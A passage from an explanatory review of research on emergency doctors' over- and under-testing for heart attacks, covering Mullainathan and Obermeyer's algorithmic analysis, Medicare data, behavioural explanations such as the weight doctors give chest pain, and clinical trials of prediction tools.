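The reduction in deaths is also surprisingly large. In their model, the share of the highest-risk patients who were tested was 26.5 percentage points higher in the quarter of shifts with the most testing than in the quarter with the least. Their cost calculations assume that one blockage in five is fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm, so treating 20 blockages would prevent about one death. Even if every extra test found a blockage, 26.5 more tests per 100 patients would prevent only one or two deaths. The estimated reduction is about two standard errors from zero, so it may be too high by chance. Triage teams that spotted more heart problems may also have helped these patients in ways other than testing. The comparison is good evidence that high-risk patients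 benefit from more attention to their hearts, but it does not reliably show how many lives the tests themselves would save.

### How many tests are missing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the tests doctors fail to order amount to between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of those they do order. The lower figure counts only the highest-risk fifth of patients, for whom more testing was associated with lower mortality. In the data for the shift comparison, doctors tested 18.1 percent of these patients on average, but 32.3 percent on the quarter of shifts that tested most. Raising the rate to 32.3 percent on every shift would add 15.6 percent to the current number of tests.

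The higher figure extends this to every risk group in which tests are good value for the patients who now get them. It is based on the assumption that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. The ECG results give reason to doubt this, so the lower figure has much better support. Neither figure is based on testing everyone in a group, since some patients might go untested even on the shifts with the most testing.

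In a simulation of better testing that Mullainathan and Obermeyer call very conservative, the total number of tests falls by 47 percent, but 29 percent of the worthwhile tests go to patients doctors don't currently test.

### Medicare patients

One famous hospital may not be typical, so the 2022 paper checks the hospital results against national Medicare insurance claims from more than 4 million emergency visits between 2009 and 2013. By the same $150,000 standard, 52.6 percent of tests in the claims were wasteful. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) had begun the project by applying machine learning to Medicare claims in the first version of the paper, *Who is Tested for Heart Attack and Who Should Be*.

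Under-testing is harder to establish from claims data, which contain no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted only high-risk untested patients who went on to have an adverse event, as if doctors could have known who they would be. They estimated that the missing tests equaled 17.9 percent of those currently done, and regard this as a lower bound. But the estimate assumes that a test would have helped all of these patients, including those who died of something else.

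The reported rates are also inconsistent. In the highest-risk group, 3.8 percent of untested patients had a diagnosed adverse event and another 1.5 percent died, for a total of 5.3 percent. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer give 5.3 percent as the rate for all untested Medicare patients too. They report that the rate rises with predicted risk, so the two figures can't both be right. The Medicare data therefore support the finding of over-testing much better than the finding of under-testing.

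Another study of Medicare patients suggests that emergency doctors rarely miss heart attacks. According to UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed*, the emergency physician Daniel Waxman and colleagues looked at patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 2007 and 2014 and counted how many had been sent home from an emergency department in the days before. To allow for coincidence, they subtracted the rate of such visits by the same patients in earlier periods. They concluded that doctors had missed 2.3 percent of heart attacks.

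The hospital study seems to imply a much higher figure. If all 45 or so adverse events in the highest-risk fifth of untested patients were missed blockages, doctors would have missed about one in seven of the blockages in the hold-out data. The two studies count different things. Waxman's method leaves out patients who died before diagnosis or whom doctors admitted but never tested, but unlike a simple count of adverse events, it allows for coincidence. Waxman's low miss rate is a good reason to think that many of the 45 events had other causes, and to prefer the lower estimates of under-testing.

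### Outcomes that don't depend on the decision

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by studying a decision that doesn't determine whether they see the outcome. Ribers and Ullrich did this with Danish doctors who treat urinary tract infections. The doctor sends a urine sample to a laboratory, but the result takes several days. The patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to decide at once whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The result later shows whether the patient had a bacterial infection, whatever the doctor decided.

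Over a third of the doctors did not use the patient information in the administrative data. In a simulation, giving doctors the algorithm's predictions cut prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection by 44 percent, although doctors also treated 13 percent fewer bacterial infections. Ribers and Ullrich then simulated an equal fall in total prescriptions by making doctors more reluctant to prescribe. Needless prescriptions fell less, by 33 percent, and treated infections fell more, by 20 percent. A third policy moved prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients, which reduced the total by 10 percent without leaving more infections untreated.

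The study is still partly affected by selective labels, because a result exists only if the doctor sent a sample for testing. Ribers and Ullrich present evidence that the results of rapid tests in the clinic are unlikely to determine which samples doctors send.

### Misjudgment or different aims

Even with perfect data on outcomes, researchers can't see what a doctor is trying to achieve. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied this problem in general, using heart attack testing as one example. In a 2022 draft of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, he proves that researchers need two kinds of assumption to show that someone misjudges risk. They have to limit which patient characteristics can affect the doctor's aims and put bounds on the outcomes they can't see. Without both, some combination of aims and private information can explain any pattern of decisions.

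Under both assumptions, a doctor who cares equally about two groups should not test the safer one while leaving members of the riskier one untested. Rambachan (2024, published version) applied this reasoning to New York judges who decide which defendants to release before trial, and found that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes about risk.

The heart attack data appear to contain a similar error. Doctors tested one group of patients with a yield of only 1.1 percent, but left patients untested in another group, where 4.9 percent soon had confirmed heart damage or a dangerous rhythm. If even a quarter of those events came from a blockage that was present at the visit, doctors ranked the two groups' risk in the wrong order.

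That conclusion holds only if doctors have the same aims for both groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer allow for frailty, but fear of lawsuits could also matter. A doctor might worry more about being sued over a missed heart attack in a patient with chest pain than in one with vague weakness. She could then over-test the first and under-test the second while judging both risks correctly. The high-risk patients without an ECG are the best evidence against this explanation. A doctor who knew such a patient was in danger would have little reason to skip a cheap and harmless test, even if she didn't fear a lawsuit.

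## Why doctors misjudge the risk, and what might correct it

A doctor who doesn't order even an ECG for a high-risk patient has probably not thought of a heart attack. To see why doctors might overlook the danger, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the same data to build two models, one predicting whether a test will find a blockage and the other predicting whether a doctor will order the test. Differences between the two predictions suggest what doctors miss or exaggerate.

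### A simpler model of risk

LASSO, one of the two methods in the algorithm, controls a model's size by penalizing complexity. Loosening the penalty lets in more variables. Larger models capture more of the real pattern, until they start to fit noise. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a series of LASSO models, with up to 1,500 variables each, to predict yield. They then checked how well each model predicted yield in the hold-out data and how well it predicted whom doctors tested.

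The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, compared with 224 for the model that best predicted yield. Mullainathan and Obermeyer see this as a sign of bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited attention and memory simplify hard problems.

They tested the idea with two regressions:

test = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × simple risk + *β*₂ × (complex risk − simple risk)

yield = *γ*₀ + *γ*₁ × simple risk + *γ*₂ × (complex risk − simple risk)

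Simple risk is the prediction of the 49-variable model, and complex risk is the prediction of the 224-variable model. If doctors use only simple risk, the extra information in complex risk should have no effect on testing (*β*₂ = 0) but should still predict yield (*γ*₂ > 0). The estimates were −0.005 for *β*₂ (standard error 0.033) and 1.10 for *γ*₂ (standard error 0.24). If two patients have the same simple risk but one has a complex risk 10 percentage points higher, her test is about 11 points more likely to be positive, yet doctors are no more likely to order it.

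Private information can't easily explain this. If doctors had noticed the same risk at the bedside, they would have tested the second patient more often, even without reading her record.

The extra information adds fairly little, though, raising the share of the variation in yield that the regression explains from 21.8 to 22.7 percent. The comparison also doesn't count the variables that doctors use. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained all the models to predict yield, so a variable that has nothing to do with blockages should get little weight in any of them. A doctor who used the 49 useful variables and also paid attention to a hundred irrelevant ones could produce the same result.

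In 1989, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies that pitted expert judgment against statistical formulas. Mullainathan and Obermeyer summarize their view as being that people use models that are too complex, and that formulas do better because they are simpler. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude instead that emergency doctors use models that are too simple, and suggest that modern methods may be better at fitting complex phenomena. But doctors could make both mistakes, neglecting useful details in a patient's record while responding to details that don't matter. The 49-variable result is evidence of the first mistake but does not rule out the second.

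Mullainathan and Obermeyer also asked how much of the under-testing such simplification could explain. They ranked patients by how far the simple model's risk estimate fell below the full algorithm's. The fifth of patients with the largest shortfall included 74.2 percent of the high-risk untested patients. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected these patients for their high risk under the full algorithm, and a simpler model will usually give such patients a lower estimate, whatever doctors do. A comparison with high-risk patients whom doctors did test would be more informative.

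### Chest pain and the typical heart attack

Doctors seem to weigh most of the 49 variables roughly in line with their importance, but to give chest pain too much weight. Chest pain raises the risk of a blockage, but it raises the chance of being tested by much more. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were nearly seven times as likely as other patients to be tested, a difference of 16 percentage points.

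Chest pain is salient, or hard to ignore. To test whether doctors generally give too much weight to salient information, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained extra models that each used only one kind of information, such as symptoms. The full algorithm already accounts for what symptoms reveal about risk. Among patients with the same full predicted risk, the decisions of a doctor who weighed symptoms correctly would therefore not vary with the symptom-only prediction.

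For patients with the same predicted risk based on all the information, the table shows how testing changed when the risk predicted from one kind of information alone was 10 percentage points higher.

| Information | Change in testing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | +8.6 |
| Demographics | +1.4 |
| Past diagnoses | +0.5 |
| Past procedures | −0.5 |
| Past laboratory results and vital signs | −2.1 |

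Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms and demographics and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer connect this to medical training, where case reports open with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A series of laboratory values over two years is harder to take in. Patients in the top quarter of symptom risk were 5.3 percentage points more likely to get a test, an increase equivalent to moving from the middle of the risk distribution to the 89th percentile.

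Chest pain is also the stereotypical symptom of a heart attack. Psychologists call such a feature representative. In one model of stereotyping, the doctor starts from the true probability of a blockage given the symptom, then multiplies it by a factor that grows with how much more common the symptom is among patients with a blockage than among those without one. The true probability already reflects that ratio, so she in effect counts it twice. For example, suppose 2 percent of patients have a blockage and a symptom is four times as common among them as among the rest. A patient with that symptom has a risk of about 7.5 percent. A doctor who doubled this figure because the symptom is so typical would act as if the risk were 15 percent.

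Mullainathan and Obermeyer identified nine representative symptoms, including chest pain and shortness of breath. Dizziness and nausea were not representative, because they were more common in patients without a blockage. The 7 percent of patients with the highest risk from representative symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than expected from their full predicted risk. This increase is equivalent to moving from the middle of the risk distribution to the 98th percentile.

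When the regression included representative symptoms, the coefficient on symptoms in general fell from 0.89 to 0.27. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the remaining effect as insignificant, but their table shows that it is more than four standard errors from zero. Representative symptoms therefore account for most, but not all, of the excess weight on symptoms. Some of the nine representative symptoms are also more than stereotypes. For example, one is a referral from another doctor who was concerned about a blockage, which an emergency doctor has good reason to take seriously.

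A deeper problem is that predicted risk may differ from true risk. Suppose 1,000 patients come in with chest pain and 1,000 with dizziness. Every patient with chest pain has a 10 percent risk of a blockage. Fifty of the dizzy patients have alarming ECGs and the same 10 percent risk, while the other 950 have a risk of only 1 percent. A doctor who tests patients when their risk exceeds 5 percent rightly tests everyone with chest pain and just 50 of the dizzy patients. In both groups, 10 percent of those tested have a blockage, so an algorithm trained on these results without the ECGs predicts a 10 percent risk for all 2,000 patients. The doctor then appears to give chest pain far too much weight, although she has made no mistake.

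Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on psychology only suggestive, partly because of such hidden differences between patients. Their main evidence for under-testing comes from adverse events, but in the regressions on symptoms they compare testing only with predicted risk.

### Doctors who know their limits

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu offer a different explanation for mistaken care. In their model, radiologists know that their readings are noisy. Missing a sick patient is worse than raising a false alarm, so a less skilled radiologist lowers her bar for a diagnosis. She then raises more false alarms than a skilled colleague, even without a financial incentive, and can still miss sick patients whose signs she misreads. If the model is applied to heart attack, doctors could both over-test and under-test even though they correctly understand how little they know.

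The 49-variable result also fits this account, because a doctor who knew she couldn't absorb a long laboratory history, and allowed for it, would fail to respond to the extra information. The pattern of errors is better evidence for Mullainathan and Obermeyer's explanation. Random noise would not make doctors consistently favor chest pain over laboratory results, although private information might make them appear to.

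The difference also affects what might help. A doctor who knows that her judgment is noisy should welcome a better prediction, but one who believes her own estimate has little reason to change it when an algorithm disagrees.

### Pressure to test less

At the hospital, doctors on low-testing shifts cut valuable tests along with the less valuable ones. If they had judged risk correctly, they would have cut the least valuable tests first.

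| | Lowest-testing quarter of shifts | Highest-testing quarter of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk patients tested | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest-risk patients tested | 5.8% | 32.3% |

Testing was 87 percent lower for the lowest-risk patients and 82 percent lower for the highest-risk ones on low-testing shifts than on high-testing shifts. The hospital had roughly 30 patients in the lowest-risk group for each one in the highest. The following estimates use the same illustrative values as before ($5,000 per test, $100,000 gained per treatment). For 3,000 lowest-risk patients, moving from a high-testing to a low-testing shift removes 78 tests, for a net gain of about $300,000 at the usual yield for that group. For 100 highest-risk patients, it removes 26 or 27 tests, for a net loss of about $1 million if those tests had the usual yield for high-risk patients.

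Medicare data show a similar pattern. Hospitals in areas with more testing test patients more at every level of risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that paying doctors to test less could do harm as well as good. Baicker and colleagues had argued much the same about patients, who may give up valuable drugs when they have to pay more for them.

No one changed the incentives in these comparisons. The shifts differed in who worked at the triage desk, and hospitals in different areas differ in many ways. A doctor who had to justify each test might think harder about which ones to drop. The data show that less testing does not automatically mean better testing, but not how doctors would respond to a particular payment rule.

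Experience seems to have a different effect. With each year since residency, doctors tested about 0.05 percentage points fewer of their patients, a relative fall of about 1.7 percent. (The paper's text swaps the two units, but its table makes the sizes clear.) However, the share of the highest-risk patients they tested rose by 0.58 percentage points a year. More experienced doctors therefore tested fewer patients and chose better which ones to test, which agrees with the link between skill and restraint that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found among radiologists.

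Mullainathan and Obermeyer caution that this is only a correlation. Less accurate doctors might leave emergency medicine sooner, for example. If doctors do learn on the job, they learn from incomplete information, much like the algorithm. They see the results of the tests they order, but may never hear that a patient they sent home had a heart attack.

### Putting predictions to use

Testing falls by 47 percent in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's simulation. Of every 100 current tests, about 62 are not worth their cost. Dropping those and adding about 16 for high-risk patients leaves 53 or 54. The average cost per life-year falls from $89,714 to $59,390.

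Mullainathan and Obermeyer propose several ways to use an algorithm's risk predictions to correct doctors' errors. Hospitals could show doctors the predictions during the visit, so that doctors could combine them with information the algorithm lacks. Medical schools could teach with them, which would be safer than having doctors learn by trial and error on patients. Insurers could adopt "precision pricing", in which payment for a test depends on the patient's predicted risk and the test's result.

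Precision pricing might be the hardest to get right. If an insurer paid more for tests of patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, a doctor who skipped the test because a bruise explained a patient's pain would lose money. Paying partly for what the tests find would reduce that loss, since this patient's test would probably be negative. Obermeyer lists how best to combine human and algorithmic judgment as an open question, given that doctors will always know things the algorithm doesn't.

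Mullainathan and Obermeyer also assume in their simulation that doctors would act on the predictions. They considered a randomized experiment beyond the scope of their paper, and no trial of their algorithm appears to have been published since. The best available evidence on how doctors respond to such predictions comes from trials of other tools.

### When doctors see a prediction

One older tool for reducing over-testing used only eight variables. MDedge's *Computerized Test Predicted Acute Coronary Syndrome in the ED* describes a randomized trial with 400 low-risk patients who had chest pain. Staff entered details such as sweating, signs on the ECG and whether pressing on the chest reproduced the pain, and the software estimated the chance of a blockage. Patients in the software group had less needless chest imaging and fewer return visits. Much of what the software used is information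 that doctors have but Mullainathan and Obermeyer's main model lacks.

A much larger trial, RAPIDx AI, took place in South Australia in 2023. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned six hospitals to use an AI tool and six to continue as usual. The tool helped doctors interpret a raised troponin level, which can result from a blocked artery, but also from kidney disease, infection or hard exercise. It estimated the probability of a type 1 heart attack, in which a fatty deposit in a coronary artery ruptures. The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) explains that the tool also gave a prognosis and recommended treatment.

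The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. Within six months, 26.0 percent of patients at the AI hospitals and 26.4 percent at the others died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a heart or circulatory problem. However, the tool seemed to change care. Among patients it did not classify as having a type 1 heart attack, 5.2 percent at the AI hospitals had an invasive coronary angiogram, the x-ray part of a catheterization, compared with 9.4 percent elsewhere. Among those it did classify that way, 82 percent at the AI hospitals got statins, compared with 68 percent elsewhere.

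Derek Chew, the trial's senior investigator, said at a press conference that the better diagnoses the algorithms made possible had not translated into better outcomes, according to Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes among patients* (2024). But if the angiograms that doctors skipped were needless, most of the benefit would be in lower costs and fewer complications, which the trial's main outcome would largely not measure. The trial is encouraging about what the 2022 paper calls over-testing. It provides little evidence about patients whom nobody suspects of having a heart attack, because the tool needs a troponin result. At the hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, 41 percent of patients in the highest-risk quarter had neither a test nor a troponin result.

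Doctors may also see a good prediction and not act on it. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial with 1,303 internal medicine patients at an emergency department in Maastricht, the Netherlands. An algorithm used routine laboratory results, age and sex to predict death within 31 days. Doctors saw its score for 644 of the patients, but only after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan.

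The score predicted death better than the doctors did. When one patient died and another survived, it gave the one who died the higher risk 84 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 76 percent for different measures of the doctors' intuition. In about a quarter of cases, the score was higher than the doctor had expected. Yet doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients, and 45 patients died in each group.

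One explanation is that a doctor can know a patient's risk of death is high without knowing what to do about it. The score also arrived after she had formed a plan. A doctor who trusted her own estimate, as doctors do in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, might have ignored the score even if it had arrived earlier.

The first explanation is incomplete, because warnings about the risk of death changed outcomes in another trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, published in 2024, reports a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians, in which software read patients' ECGs and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6 percent of patients in the warning group died within 90 days, against 4.3 percent in the comparison group.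 The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs. The Maastricht trial was too small to detect a difference of that size in deaths, but a hidden benefit is unlikely because its doctors didn't change their plans.

An ECG alert can help only patients who get an ECG. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* describes a system by Tsai and colleagues that starts earlier, by flagging patients who are likely to need an ECG within two hours of triage. With the system, fewer patients missed an ECG they needed, and doctors detected more treatable heart rhythm problems within 48 hours. This comes closest to helping the unsuspected patients in the 2022 paper, but an ECG cannot establish that an artery is blocked, so the doctor still has to decide whether to order a test that can.
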